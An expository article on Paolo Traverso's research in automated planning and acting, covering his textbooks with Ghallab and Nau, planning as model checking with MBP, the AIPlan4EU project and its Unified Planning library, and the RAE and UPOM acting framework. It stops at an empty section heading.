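# Paolo Traverso's research on automated planning and acting, and the textbooks with Ghallab and Nau

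## Paolo Traverso, his institute and the three textbooks

Paolo Traverso is an Italian computer scientist who works on automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program uses a model of what actions do to compute which ones will reach a goal. He has spent his research career at one institute in Trento, in northern Italy, now part of Fondazione Bruno Kessler (FBK), and he directed its computing centre until the end of 2020. People read him for planning as model checking, which he helped to develop as a way of computing plans that carry a guarantee even when actions have uncertain outcomes. They also read him for the three textbooks he wrote with Malik Ghallab of the French laboratory LAAS-CNRS and Dana Nau of the University of Maryland: *Automated Planning: Theory and Practice* (2004), *Automated Planning and Acting* (2016) and *Acting, Planning, and Learning* (2025).

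### What a planner computes

Suppose a robot is in a hall and has to get into a room behind a closed door. A planner needs a formal description of this problem. In the notation of Nau's lecture slides *Deterministic Representation and Acting* (2025), a state is an assignment of values to a set of variables. Two variables are enough here: the robot's location, which is either *hall* or *room*, and the door, which is either *closed* or *open*. The initial state is {location = hall, door = closed}.

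Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the robot can perform it, and effects, which are the values it changes:

- **open**: precondition location = hall and door = closed; effect door ← open
- **enter**: precondition location = hall and door = open; effect location ← room

To predict what an action does, the planner copies the current state and changes only the variables that the effects mention. Nau writes the result as γ(s, a), the state that follows when the robot performs action a in state s. If the preconditions fail in s, the action is not applicable and γ(s, a) has no value. The states, the actions and γ make up the planning domain. A planning problem consists of a domain, an initial state and a goal, which here is location = room. A plan is a sequence of actions, and it solves the problem if each action is applicable in the state where it is performed and the last state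 satisfies the goal. The plan ⟨open, enter⟩ is a solution because the first action leads to {hall, open} and the second to {room, open}. The one-step plan ⟨enter⟩ is not a solution, because the door is still closed.

Seen this way, planning is a search for a path in a graph whose nodes are states and whose edges are actions. The door problem has four nodes. Nau (2013), in *Lecture slides for Automated Planning*, counts 10^277 states for a harbour with five locations, three robot vehicles, three pallets and 100 containers, compared with roughly 10^87 particles in the universe. No program can store that graph, so planners generate states from the initial one as they need them and use estimates of the remaining distance to decide where to search next. Even deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete in the standard formulation, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can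 solve with a reasonable amount of memory, though solving them may take impractically long.

### The classical assumptions

All of this assumes that the door opens when the robot tries to open it. Nau lists eight such assumptions, and researchers call a problem that meets all eight a classical planning problem. The door example alone can show how each assumption can fail.

| Assumption | How it can fail at the door |
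|---|---|
| There are finitely many states and actions | The robot's position is a point in continuous space, not just "hall" or "room" |
| The robot always knows the current state | From where it stands it cannot tell whether the door is open |
| Each action has exactly one outcome | The gripper slips and the door stays shut |
| Nothing changes except through the robot's actions | Somebody closes the door as the robot approaches |
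| The goal is only a condition on the final state | The robot has to go in and out all night, so there is no final state |
| A plan is a fixed sequence of actions | The robot needs a branch: if the door is locked, fetch the key |
| Actions take no time | The door swings shut after ten seconds |
| Planning ends before acting begins | The robot has to change its plan halfway through |

Few real environments satisfy the whole list. Nau defends the classical model on practical grounds, arguing that its wrong predictions do little harm as long as they are rare and their consequences mild. That defence covers a robot that can try the handle again, but not one that can break something.

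Much of Traverso's research, and a growing share of the three books, drops these assumptions one by one. In planning as model checking, an action can have several possible outcomes, with no probabilities attached, and later versions also allow goals about the whole course of events. Temporal planning gives actions a duration and lets them overlap. Work on acting ends the separation between making a plan and carrying it out. Each change makes planning harder. If the gripper can slip, for example, a list of actions is no longer enough, and the plan has to specify what to do in each state the robot might end up in.

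### From theorem proving and railways to planning

Traverso took a degree in electronic engineering in Genoa and spent four years with the consulting firm Andersen, part of that time in its AI department in Chicago. In 1989 he joined IRST, the Trento institute that later became FBK's computing centre. IRST had opened in 1986 and, according to Traverso's *Curriculum Vitae*, was the first centre in Italy devoted entirely to AI. From November 1989 to June 1990 he was a visiting researcher in Alan Bundy's group in Edinburgh, which worked on computer theorem proving. One of his topics there was proof planning, in which a program outlines a proof before filling in the steps.

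Traverso then spent several years in industry working on safety-critical systems, many of them for railways. From 1993 he led projects with two companies of the Italian Ansaldo group. One project automated the validation of an interlocking, the system that stops signals and points from sending trains into each other's path. Another covered the design and validation of a radio control centre for high-speed lines. Validating such a system means checking whether any sequence of events could bring it into a dangerous state. Planning under uncertainty is the reverse problem of choosing actions that reach the goal whatever sequence of events occurs. Planning as model checking applies techniques that engineers had built for verification to this problem, and the railway projects probably influenced that approach.

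From November 1999 to the end of 2006 Traverso headed the institute's Automated Reasoning Systems division, which grew from about 30 people to about 80 and covered planning, automated deduction, machine learning and software engineering. He then directed the information and communication technology centre until December 2020. FBK's profile page *Paolo Traverso* gives 2007 as the start of that job, while his CV gives March 2008. He spent the months in between on the committee that set up the new foundation, which may explain the different dates. Since January 2021 he has been FBK's Director of Strategic Planning.

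### Three books, three arrangements

*Automated Planning* (2004) organizes its material mainly by planning technique. Chapters 2 to 9 cover classical planning, and later chapters cover hand-written control knowledge, time and scheduling, uncertainty, and finally, at length, applications. Research at the time was overwhelmingly about classical planning, and in her foreword Martha Pollack singles out the fact that the authors chose not to give it a proportional share of the pages. She also highlights the case studies, including Remote Agent, the planning software aboard the space probe Deep Space 1, and the bridge-playing program Bridge Baron.

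Ghallab, Nau and Traverso began their second book, *Automated Planning and Acting*, as an update of the first. According to its preface, they looked at the state of the field and decided to write about planning and acting together, an approach they had already argued for in a 2014 position paper. Classical planning is reduced to part of one of the eight chapters. Each core chapter covers how to plan and act with one type of model (deterministic, refinement methods, temporal, nondeterministic or probabilistic).

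In the classical planning model, opening a door is a single action with a precondition and an effect. In the opening chapter of *Automated Planning and Acting*, Ghallab, Nau and Traverso instead treat it as a task that the robot works out on the spot, once it can see what kind of door it is facing. They concede that many machines, such as welding robots and driverless trains, don't need this reasoning because their designers have already thought through the surroundings they run in. A machine needs it when it has to work without an operator and its tasks and surroundings vary, and even then a plan is seldom enough. Their example is a hotel guest who needs no plan to get back to his room but keeps making decisions on the way. He takes the stairs because the lift is on another floor, then remembers that his key is on the breakfast table.

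The 2004 book devoted much of its length to applications, but Ghallab, Nau and Traverso admit that most of the technical material in its successor is theoretical. They announced a further volume on applications, but their next book was about learning.

*Acting, Planning, and Learning* (2025) has 24 chapters. After the introduction, seven of its eight parts each cover one type of model: deterministic, hierarchical task networks (which break tasks into subtasks), probabilistic, nondeterministic, hierarchical refinement, temporal, and the motion and manipulation models of robotics. Each of these parts has chapters on acting, planning and learning with its model, whereas the 2016 book had only one section on learning. The last part has a chapter on large language models and one on sensing, monitoring and reasoning about goals. According to the preface, some sections present new material that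 nobody has yet implemented or tested, so the book is partly a research programme, and some of it is less established than readers expect of a textbook.

### How the books were received

Praise for the three textbooks is easy to find, but most of it comes from their own endorsements and forewords. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University endorsed *Automated Planning* (2004) as "a much needed and timely compendium". In her foreword to *Automated Planning and Acting* (2016), Sylvie Thiébaux described the first book as still the only comprehensive textbook on the field and predicted that the second would shape the next decade. In the endorsements of *Acting, Planning, and Learning* (2025), Stuart Russell of Berkeley recommended the book to "every serious student of AI", and Hector Geffner of RWTH Aachen called it "an original and ambitious work of synthesis".

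Publishers and authors solicit endorsements and forewords, so none of these is an independent review, although Cambridge University Press (2025) prints the ones for the third book under the heading "Reviews". The endorsers also come from a small circle. Geffner endorsed the first book as well and commented on drafts of the second, and Thiébaux later wrote a section of the third. Derek Long's 2005 review of *Automated Planning* in the journal *Industrial Robot* is the closest to an outside judgement, though he had also endorsed the book. Long, a planning researcher at the University of Strathclyde, thought the book filled a significant gap and liked its attention to applications, but warned that it was not light reading and that parts of it required real knowledge of computer science.

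Teaching is better evidence, since a lecturer who builds a course on a book has to rely on it for a whole term. The University of Edinburgh's course *Automated Planning* used the 2004 volume as its main textbook. The University of Münster's course *Automated Planning and Acting* takes its name from the 2016 one, and its lectures cover the same model types in the same order. Damien Pellier's course *Automated Planning* lists both. These courses show that people outside the authors' own universities teach from the books, though three courses are too few to show how widely the books circulate.

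### AIPlan4EU: getting planners into companies

Companies had mostly stayed away from automated planning, and from January 2021 to December 2023 Traverso coordinated AIPlan4EU, an EU-funded project to encourage them to use it. The project's description in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, under *Practical artificial intelligence planning for practitioners and SMEs*, lists three obstacles: practitioners struggle to find the right technique for a given problem, there are no shared standards, and the expertise needed to put a company's knowledge into a planner is hard to find. According to Nau's 2013 slides, most of the successful planning systems in real use at that time were programs tailored to one domain, such as Mars exploration or sheet-metal bending, and their tricks didn't transfer to other domains. A general planner needs only a description of the actions, but it is slower,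 and each one accepts only certain kinds of problem.

FBK (2020) reported total funding of 5 million euros, with almost half reserved for outsiders, who could apply through open calls with new use cases or tools. The fifteen partners included Airbus, Procter & Gamble, the energy contractor Saipem, and research groups from France, Germany, Sweden, Switzerland and Italy. The use cases on the AI4Europe platform included farm work, warehouse robots and urban traffic control.

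The main technical product is a programming library called Unified Planning, which Micheli, Bit-Monnot and colleagues (2025) describe in *Unified Planning*. Before it, a user usually had to write the problem in a specialised language and then install a planner that might not support many of the features used in the description. With the library, the user builds the model in Python, which many engineers already know. The software identifies the features the model uses, such as durations or numeric quantities like battery charge, and checks them against the list of features each installed planner supports. It then calls a suitable planner and returns the plan as a Python object. If no planner supports some feature, the library can sometimes rewrite the problem into an equivalent one without it. Other functions check whether a plan is valid, repair a broken one or replan when the problem changes.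 By the time of the paper, more than 40 planners worked through the library. Traverso is not a co-author, but Micheli and colleagues thank him for discussions that helped steer the work.

On 17 December 2025, two years after the project's funding ended, Valentini (2025), in *New release v1.3.0*, announced a version of the library that supports processes and events, meaning changes that happen without the robot doing anything. The common interface therefore also no longer requires the classical assumption that only the robot's actions change the world. It is much less clear how many companies use the library. Micheli and colleagues mention an underwater robot and planning competitions, and they counted 194 users who had bookmarked the code on GitHub, which is respectable for a research tool but small for an industrial standard.

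The library deals best with the choice of a planner out of the three obstacles, and it offers a common interface where there had been no shared standard. It does less about the shortage of modelling expertise. Users can work in Python instead of an obscure language, but somebody still has to decide which variables describe the factory and what each action does to them, and the planner will use that description even if it is wrong.

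## Planning as model checking

Model checking also starts from somebody's description of a system. For example, an engineer models a railway interlocking as a finite-state machine, which is a set of states and the possible moves between them. The engineer then writes a requirement as a logical formula, such as that two trains never share a section of track, and the model checker determines whether every behaviour of the machine satisfies it. In planning as model checking, the machine is the planning domain and the formula is the goal. But a robot can choose its actions, so the planner looks for choices that make the formula true and returns them as a policy, a table that gives an action for each state.

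### From the 1997 paper to the 2003 article

Traverso developed planning as model checking at IRST with several colleagues, above all Alessandro Cimatti, the first author of most of the papers. The first paper was *Planning via Model Checking* (1997), by Cimatti, Enrico Giunchiglia, Fausto Giunchiglia and Traverso. They built a planner called MBP (Model Based Planner), whose search always ends, either by finding an optimal plan or by establishing that no plan exists. In 2008 the planning conference ICAPS gave the paper its Influential Paper Award, a prize for work at least ten years old.

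Cimatti, Roveri and Traverso (1998), in *Strong Planning in Non-Deterministic Domains via Model Checking*, showed how to compute plans that succeed however the actions turn out, a problem they described as still open. Their *Automatic OBDD-Based Generation of Universal Plans in Non-Deterministic Domains* (1998) added a fallback for problems that have no such plan, in which the planner looks for a trial-and-error strategy, such as trying to pick up a block until the gripper holds it. Daniele, Traverso and Vardi (1999), in *Strong Cyclic Planning Revisited*, defined these strategies in temporal logic and proved that their algorithm finds one whenever one exists. *Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (Cimatti, Pistore, Roveri and Traverso, 2003) brought the whole theory together in one journal article, which planning researchers still cite for the definitions.

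### Three kinds of solution

If the robot at the closed door has a gripper that can slip, the action *open* may either open the door or leave everything as it was. Exec(q, a) is the set of states that action a can lead to from state q, so Exec({hall, closed}, open) contains both {hall, open} and {hall, closed}.

A policy in such a domain has many possible runs, which branch wherever an action can turn out in more than one way. Computation tree logic (CTL) is a language for statements about branching futures. In its formulas E means "on some future", A means "on every future" and F means "at some point". With b for the goal condition, here location = room, the three kinds of solution are:

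| Solution | CTL formula | What it requires of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | EF b | At least one possible run reaches the goal |
| Strong | AF b | Every possible run reaches the goal |
| Strong cyclic | A(EF b W b) | On every run, the goal stays reachable until the robot reaches it |

The W in the last formula is a "weak until", which requires EF b to hold until b does but doesn't require b ever to hold. A run of a strong cyclic solution can therefore go on forever, as long as the goal remains reachable from every state along it.

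Suppose the robot can also force the door, which either opens it or jams it for good. Forcing the door and then entering is a weak solution, because one of the two outcomes lets the robot into the room. It is not a strong cyclic solution, because the robot can't get in once the door has jammed. Trying the handle until it works is a strong cyclic solution, but not a strong one, since the gripper might slip every time.

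### Working back from the goal

MBP computes strong solutions backwards. Its basic operation is the strong preimage of a set of states Q:

{(q, a) : a is applicable in q and Exec(q, a) ⊆ Q}

This is the set of all pairs of a state and an action for which every possible outcome lies in Q. The algorithm repeats the operation in a loop:

1. Put the goal states into the solved set and start with an empty policy.
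2. Compute the strong preimage of the solved set, and discard every pair whose state is already solved.
3. If no pairs remain, stop. The solved set has reached a fixpoint, and a strong solution exists only if the initial state is in it.
4. Otherwise add the pairs to the policy and their states to the solved set, and go back to step 2.

In the door example, the first round adds {hall, open} with the action *enter*. The second round adds nothing, because from {hall, closed}, *open* may leave the robot where it is and *force* may jam the door, and neither resulting state is in the solved set. The loop stops without reaching the initial state, so the problem has no strong solution.

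If a corridor also leads from the hall to a second doorway with no door, the robot can *go round* from the hall to the corridor and *step in* from the corridor to the room. Both actions always work. The first round now also adds the corridor states with *step in*. On the second round, {hall, closed} with *go round* qualifies because its only outcome is a corridor state, which is already solved. The robot therefore has a two-step strong solution.

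The second preimage also contains {hall, open} with *go round*, but step 2 discards that pair because the robot already has a shorter way in from that state. Without this rule, the policy could send the robot in circles among states already solved.

The loop gives the right answer for both solved and unsolved states. Every action in the policy leads only to states from earlier rounds, so a state added in round n is at most n steps from the goal, even in the worst case. When the loop stops, every action available in an unsolved state has at least one outcome that is also unsolved. Unlucky outcomes could therefore keep the robot out of the solved set forever, whatever policy it followed.

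### Trying again, and the fairness assumption

Cimatti and colleagues find strong cyclic solutions by elimination. They start with every pair of a non-goal state and an action applicable in it. They delete a pair if it might lead to a non-goal state with no action left, or if the remaining pairs offer no path from its state to the goal, and repeat this until nothing changes. A final pass removes actions that make no progress, such as closing a door that is already open. In the door example without the corridor, the procedure deletes *force* because no action is available once the door has jammed, but it keeps *open*.

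The same methods can determine whether a state is safe. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (2026) describes a translation into strong cyclic planning that makes every forbidden state a dead end and adds an artificial goal as a possible outcome of actions taken in other states. A policy then always has a chance of reaching the artificial goal if and only if it can never enter a dead end.

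A strong cyclic solution reaches its goal only if the world is fair. In *Fair LTL Synthesis for Non-Deterministic Systems Using Strong Cyclic Planners*, Patrizi, Lipovetzky and Geffner define this to mean that if a run performs an action in the same state infinitely often, each of the action's possible outcomes must occur infinitely often. They consider this typical of natural rather than adversarial events. A slipping gripper probably meets the condition, but a person holding a door shut does not. Researchers still rely on the assumption, for instance in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026), which is about undoing the effects of actions.

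Fairness also puts no limit on how long success takes. If each attempt works with some fixed probability, however small, the robot will almost certainly get in eventually. But the model contains no probabilities, so the planner produces the same policy for a gripper that slips one time in ten as for one that slips 999 times in 1,000.

### How MBP handles large sets of states

The loop needs few rounds, but each round may involve millions of states. MBP avoids listing them by using binary decision diagrams (BDDs), which its underlying model checker, NuSMV, already used for verification.

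The planner first encodes each state as a string of bits, with one bit for the door, for example, and a few more for the robot's location. A set of states then becomes a Boolean function that is true for exactly those states. A BDD represents this function as a graph in which each node tests one bit and has one edge for each value. It merges identical parts of the graph and leaves out tests that make no difference. The set of all states in which the door is open needs a single test, even if the domain also contains 100 containers with billions of possible arrangements. The size of a BDD depends on how regular the set is and on the order of the tests, rather than on the number of states.

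Actions get the same treatment. Let T(x, a, x′) be true when action a can lead from state x to state x′. The strong preimage of Q is then the formula

Applicable(x, a) ∧ ∀x′ (T(x, a, x′) → Q(x′))

and MBP computes it by operations on the diagrams, for all states at once. The saving is largest when actions have many outcomes. If seven doors can each swing open or shut after every move, a single action has 2^7 = 128 outcomes. A planner that lists outcomes one by one has to deal with all of them, but in a BDD the doors simply drop out of the description, because any combination is possible.

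### Goals that need memory

A night watchman's goal is never finished, so it can't be stated as a condition on the final state, as reaching a room can. Pistore and Traverso (2001), in *Planning as Model Checking for Extended Goals in Non-Deterministic Domains*, therefore allowed any CTL formula as a goal. Such a formula can require one thing of all runs and another of only some. For example, with G for "always", AG ¬jammed ∧ EF b requires that the robot never jam the door on any run and that it get into the room on at least one.

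A policy that looks only at the current state cannot always achieve these goals. Suppose a robot has to keep visiting two rooms with a hall between them, which is written in CTL as AG(AF room1 ∧ AF room2). Such a policy has one entry for the hall, so it sends the robot into the same room every time. The plan therefore needs an internal state to keep track of where the robot was last. Its table gives an action and a new internal state for each combination of internal and external state. Two internal states are enough here, "room 1 next" and "room 2 next". MBP builds an automaton from the goal formula to provide this memory and guide the search, as Bertoli, Cimatti and colleagues explain in *MBP*.

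### How MBP performed

Pistore, Bettin and Traverso (2001), in *Symbolic techniques for planning with extended goals in non-deterministic domains*, tested this version of MBP and found that it could handle large domains and fairly complex goals. Supporting such goals added fairly little overhead compared with algorithms that only plan to reach a final state. To show the benefit of processing sets of states at once, they also compared MBP with SIMPLAN, which examines states one at a time and was one of the few other planners that could handle such goals in nondeterministic domains.

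A common test problem for such planners, in which a robot moves objects around a building, shows the limits of symbolic methods. Kuter, Nau and colleagues (2008), in *Using Classical Planners to Solve Nondeterministic Planning Problems*, ran MBP on a version with eight rooms and seven doors, any of which may open or close after each of the robot's actions. Each object is in one of the rooms or in the robot's grip, and the robot can hold only one at a time. The number of states therefore grows exponentially with the number of objects. Three objects give about 720,000 states, and six give about 470 million. BDDs can handle the doors compactly because the robot's next move depends on few of them, but they can't ignore objects in the same way because the remaining work depends on where every object is. Each additional object also makes the plan longer, which adds rounds to the loop. Kuter and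 colleagues add that MBP doesn't estimate which states lie on a promising route, so it searched most of the state space in most of their test problems.

### Composing web services

Traverso's group mainly applied this approach to automatically combining existing online services into a new one. For example, a shop might sell furniture with delivery by ordering from a manufacturer and booking a carrier, and the customer should get both or neither. Pistore, Traverso and Bertoli (2005), in *Automated Composition of Web Services by Planning in Asynchronous Domains*, treated the requirement as the goal and each existing service as a nondeterministic machine, since the carrier may refuse the order. The plan is then a program that exchanges messages with the services. They called the domains asynchronous because services run at their own pace and messages can arrive at any time. Prices and addresses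 can take endless values, so Pistore, Marconi and colleagues, in *Automated Composition of Web Services by Planning at the Knowledge Level*, kept the search space small by modelling what the program knows instead of the values. Bertoli, Pistore and Traverso (2010), in *Automated composition of web services via planning in asynchronous domains*, proved their algorithms correct and complete and reported experiments in which the algorithms handled cases that take programmers considerable time to write by hand. These results don't show that companies adopted the method.

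### What the guarantee covers

A proof that a policy is a strong solution shows only that it works in the model. If somebody has locked the door, *open* can no longer succeed, and a robot following a strong cyclic policy will keep trying to open it forever. If the engineer forgot to model that *force* can jam the door, MBP will return forcing it as a strong solution. MBP can also validate plans, but it checks them against the same model, so validation won't reveal the mistake.

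Engineers can't solve this by listing every conceivable mishap, because strong solutions then tend to disappear. In *FONDANT*, Aminof, Nguyen and Rubin (2026) found this in two standard sets of test problems, one about air travel and one about driving with tyres that can go flat. With the original actions, none of the 15 air travel problems and only three of the 15 tyre problems had a strong solution. When they deleted the outcomes in which an action simply fails, as earlier researchers appear to have done, all 15 air travel problems and 12 of the tyre problems had one, but the guarantee no longer covered those failures.

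A policy assumes that the robot knows its current state, but under partial observability it may not. A robot that can't see the door, for example, has to plan for the set of states it might be in, called a belief state. A domain with 20 states has more than a million possible belief states. In *Strong Planning under Partial Observability*, Bertoli, Cimatti and colleagues (2006) extended MBP to search this larger space and proved that the search always ends with the right answer. MBP often beat its competitors by orders of magnitude on their benchmarks, though the number of belief states still grows exponentially with the number of states.

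Even with full observability, strong planning is EXPTIME-complete, so worst-case planning time grows exponentially with the size of the problem description. BDDs delay this growth on sufficiently regular problems, but no representation can avoid it on all problems.

### Planners that reuse classical planners

Classical planners had become very good at finding single paths through huge state spaces, and in 2008 Kuter, Nau and their co-authors found a way to use them without modification. Their program, NDP, replaces each nondeterministic action with one ordinary action per outcome, which lets the planner treat the outcome as a choice. *Open* becomes *open-and-succeed* and *open-and-slip*, and a classical planner returns ⟨open-and-succeed, enter⟩. NDP turns this plan into a policy for the real actions and checks which other outcomes might occur. If the gripper slips, the robot is back at {hall,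 closed}, for which the policy already has an action, so the strong cyclic solution is complete. If an outcome leads to a state the policy doesn't cover, NDP calls the classical planner again from there. If that fails, it bans the action that led there and searches for another plan.

NDP, using the classical planners FF and SGPlan, was much faster than MBP on the problem of a robot in a building with seven unpredictable doors. Kuter and colleagues averaged the times over 20 random problems for each number of objects from one to ten. MBP still did better on a pursuit problem called Hunter-Prey, because its BDDs compressed the states better than NDP's simpler method of grouping them. Heuristics help when most of the state space is irrelevant to the goal, but a planner that has to cover most of the space benefits from BDDs.

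Later planners combined the two advantages to some extent. PRP, from 2012, identifies the facts a plan depends on and stores the action for every state that shares those facts. For example, the instruction to enter through an open door needn't mention the containers in the yard. The PRP paper won the ICAPS Influential Paper Award in 2022. In *PRP Rebooted* (2023), Muise, McIlraith and Beck tested PRP's successor, PR2, against four other leading planners on 800 problems from 18 domains. PR2 solved at least as many problems as each of the others in 17 domains, and PRP solved only five problems that PR2 did not. MBP was no longer among the planners they compared. The third textbook also reflects the change. Its chapter *Planning with Nondeterministic Models* (2025) covers symbolic model checking after And/Or graph search and the one-action-per-outcome approach.

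Aminof and colleagues' planner FONDANT, from September 2026, returned to the backward loop. It grows the solved set from the goal, as the 2003 algorithm does, but without BDDs. In its problem descriptions, an action can require facts to be true but not false, so an additional true fact can't spoil a solution. FONDANT therefore stores only the smallest sets of facts from which the robot can be sure of reaching the goal, and each one represents all the larger sets that contain it. It found strong solutions for all 213 solvable test problems, taking at most 12.2 seconds on each. Within the limit of 30 minutes, PR2 solved 204, and FOND-SAT, which translates planning into a logical satisfiability problem, solved 162. PR2 was faster than FONDANT on most of the small problems.

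Aminof and colleagues also ran the planners on nine problems that have no strong solution. FONDANT proved this for each in under four seconds by computing the complete solved set and finding that the initial state was not in it. FOND-SAT ran out of time on all nine, and PR2 either ran out of time or could only rule out plans up to a certain size.

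## How an actor carries out tasks and plans as it goes

MBP, PR2 and FONDANT all finish planning before the robot moves. In *The actor's view of automated planning and acting* (2014), Ghallab, Nau and Traverso argued that a robot needs much more than this. Researchers had built many planners but very few actors, the paper's term for systems that choose, carry out and monitor their own actions and may call planners to help. The three considered this shortage one of the main reasons planning was so little used in practice, though they supported the claim with examples rather than deployment data.

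In their view, the actions in a plan were too abstract for a robot to perform, and this had replaced search as the bottleneck. Robot manufacturers had avoided the problem by simplifying the robot's surroundings, as they do in automated warehouses, while much of the field seemed to assume that they would package the robot's low-level commands into actions such as *goto*, *put* and *take*.

Ghallab and his co-authors distinguish two kinds of model. A descriptive model, the kind planners mostly use, specifies what an action does, such as the precondition and effect of *open* in the door example. An operational model, the kind robots run, specifies how to perform the action. To open the door, the robot has to find the handle, identify its type, grasp it, turn it, and move the arm and base together while holding on. An operational model can also cover what to do when a step goes wrong. For example,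 if the door starts to turn and then stops, the robot can look for an obstacle behind it.

The paper proposes two principles for actors. Deliberation should be hierarchical, so that each action in a plan can become a task that the actor breaks down further, often with a different kind of model. Deliberation should also continue while the actor is acting. A traveller from Trento to Canberra books the flights in advance but doesn't decide where to have lunch in Milan airport, and has to revise the plan if a delay in Hong Kong makes her miss the last connection. It makes sense to leave a plan incomplete as long as preventing the possible mistakes would take more modelling and planning than those mistakes justify.

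### The harbour at Bremen

The paper's main example is the car terminal in Bremen, which has more than 120,000 storage places and handles 18 brands of car. The plan for each car has six steps: ⟨unload, unpack, store, wait-for-order, treatment, delivery⟩. This plan doesn't require a planner, because the sequence never changes and a person can quickly write it down.

The individual steps are hard to plan in detail beforehand. To store a car, the system has to register it, assign it a place and get it there. But the car may be damaged and need repair first, or the chosen area may be unavailable. Ships, gates, trucks and storage areas also have their own procedures, and the management system can't predict how they will respond. A gate may reject a ship's request to unload. Foreseeing every such situation is impractical, and replanning after every surprise is hard while the harbour is running.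 Ghallab and colleagues therefore want the system to refine *store* only when it is handling a particular car and can detect which areas are open.

### An old problem outside planning

In their position paper, Ghallab, Nau and Traverso acknowledge that researchers in robotics and multi-agent systems had worked for years on joining planning to acting, but complain that this work hadn't changed what most planning researchers studied. In keynote slides for a workshop at ICAPS 2013, Ghallab called the change of focus "not a novel research path".

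Work on belief-desire-intention agents casts doubt on how new the approach is, though nobody seems to have published a direct rebuttal. These agents pursue their goals with a library of ready-made plans, and *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (2020) names the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS) as one of the first examples. PRS also inspired RAE, the acting program described below. *Addendum to "HTN Acting"* (2018) notes that such agents already alternate between breaking down a goal and acting on it, although they don't look ahead to compare the consequences of their options.

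According to *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (2011), planning takes so much computation that it is doubtful whether systems with tight time limits can plan as they run, which is why many researchers turned to ready-made plans. An actor that plans as it goes has to meet this objection, so the more original part of Traverso's work with Ghallab and Nau is the planner that advises RAE. It looks ahead by simulating the actor's own procedures and can stop whenever the actor needs an answer.

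### How RAE carries out a task

The Refinement Acting Engine (RAE) first appeared in *Automated Planning and Acting*. *Deliberative Acting, Online Planning and Learning with Hierarchical Operational Models* (2020), by Patra, Mason and colleagues including Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, specifies it in full.

RAE uses a library of refinement methods. Each method is a small program that gives one way to perform a task or respond to an event, and it consists of that task or event, a precondition and a body. For the harbour, a simple method might look like this:

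```
store-in-area(c, a)
  task:          store(c)
  precondition:  free-spaces(a) > 0
  body:          if status(c) = damaged then repair(c)
                 drive(c, a)
                 park(c, a)
```

Here *repair* is another task with methods of its own, while *drive* and *park* are actions that the harbour's vehicles can perform directly. The task specifies the car c but not the area a, so every area with a free space gives a separate instance of the method. When a car arrives for storage, RAE proceeds as follows:

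1. It observes the current state and collects the method instances whose preconditions hold.
2. It chooses one. Without a planner, it takes the first in an order fixed in advance.
3. It runs the body one step at a time. If the step is an action, RAE starts it and attends to other tasks until it finishes. If the step is a task, such as *repair*, RAE chooses a method for it in the same way and returns to the original body afterwards.
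4. If an action fails, the method instance fails with it. RAE observes the state again and tries another instance that is applicable now. If none is left, the failure passes up to the method that asked for the task, and RAE looks for an alternative there.

Suppose RAE sends a damaged car to area A, and other cars take the last spaces before it arrives. The *park* action fails, so RAE chooses area B and runs the method again from the top. The method's first line tests the car's current status, so RAE doesn't repair the car a second time. The new attempt starts from wherever the car is, rather than returning it to the quay as a search algorithm would when it backtracks to an earlier state.

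RAE normally won't retry a failed method instance for the same task, even if a space in area A becomes free a minute later. It also has no built-in way to stop two tasks from competing for the same space. The people who write the methods have to handle both problems.

### How UPOM chooses a method

Trying methods in a fixed order works poorly when the best storage area changes from hour to hour, so RAE can call a planner named UPOM to compare the methods. UPOM simulates them many times, in runs called rollouts. In each rollout, it runs the body of a method line by line on a copy of the current state, but instead of performing an action, it draws one of the action's possible outcomes at random. When it reaches a subtask, it picks a method for that subtask and simulates it too.

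Patra and colleagues define two ways to score a rollout. The efficiency score gives each successful action a value of 1/cost and a failed one 0. Two successive actions with values v₁ and v₂ have the combined value

v₁v₂ / (v₁ + v₂)

which is the reciprocal of their total cost. The other score measures the chance of success. It gives each action 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and multiplies the values.

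Suppose area A is near the quay, so that driving there costs 3 and parking costs 1. The efficiencies of these two steps are 1/3 and 1, which combine to (1/3 × 1) / (1/3 + 1) = 1/4. But the area is busy, and parking fails in a quarter of the rollouts, which reduces the average to 3/4 × 1/4 = 0.1875. Area B always has room, but driving there costs 9 and parking costs 1, so its efficiency is 1/10. UPOM recommends area A if it is maximising efficiency, and area B if it is maximising the chance of success, which is 1 for B and 0.75 for A.

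The efficiency score is a crude measure of delay. A failed rollout scores 0 no matter how long it took, and UPOM doesn't simulate the second attempt that RAE would make.

UPOM also has to decide which option to simulate next. It tries each one once and then chooses the method instance m with the highest value of

Q(m) + C √(log N(τ) / N(m))

where Q(m) is the average score of m so far, N(m) is the number of rollouts that have used it, N(τ) is the number that have reached the task τ, and C is a positive constant. The first term favours options that have done well, and the second favours options that UPOM has rarely tried. Suppose it has simulated area A 16 times and area B four times, with the averages above and C = 0.3. The formula gives about 0.19 + 0.13 = 0.32 for A and 0.10 + 0.26 = 0.36 for B. UPOM simulates B next, in case its first four results were misleading. The formula comes from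 UCT, an algorithm that programmers have used in many game-playing programs.

UPOM recommends a single method rather than a complete plan. RAE starts that method and calls UPOM again at the next subtask, from whatever state the world is in by then. UPOM takes the remaining steps of the current method into account, so it can prefer a repair station close to where the car will go afterwards. It starts with shallow simulations and gradually deepens them, so RAE can interrupt it at any time and use the best answer so far.

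### One set of procedures for planning and acting

In a conventional robot, the planner uses a descriptive model and a separate program carries out each action. Engineers have to write both and keep them consistent. If somebody changes the program for *drive* but not the planner's model, the planner will keep predicting the old behaviour. UPOM avoids this because it simulates the same method bodies that RAE runs, including their tests, loops and branches.

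UPOM still needs to predict how each action will turn out. If the simulator underestimates how often area A is full, UPOM will send too many cars there, even though it has simulated the method correctly. Sharing the methods therefore reduces the mismatch between plan and execution, but does not remove the part caused by wrong predictions about the physical world.

Patra and colleagues prove that UPOM's choice converges to the best available method as the number of rollouts grows to infinity. The proof assumes that rollouts have no depth limit, that there are finitely many states and methods, and that only the actor's own actions change the world. They believe they could extend the proof to outside events with known probabilities, but haven't done so. MBP's guarantee covers every outcome in the model, while UPOM's concerns an average score and holds only in the limit. UPOM's guarantee also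 doesn't strictly apply to any of the five domains in their experiments, which all have outside events.

### Learning from the planner's choices

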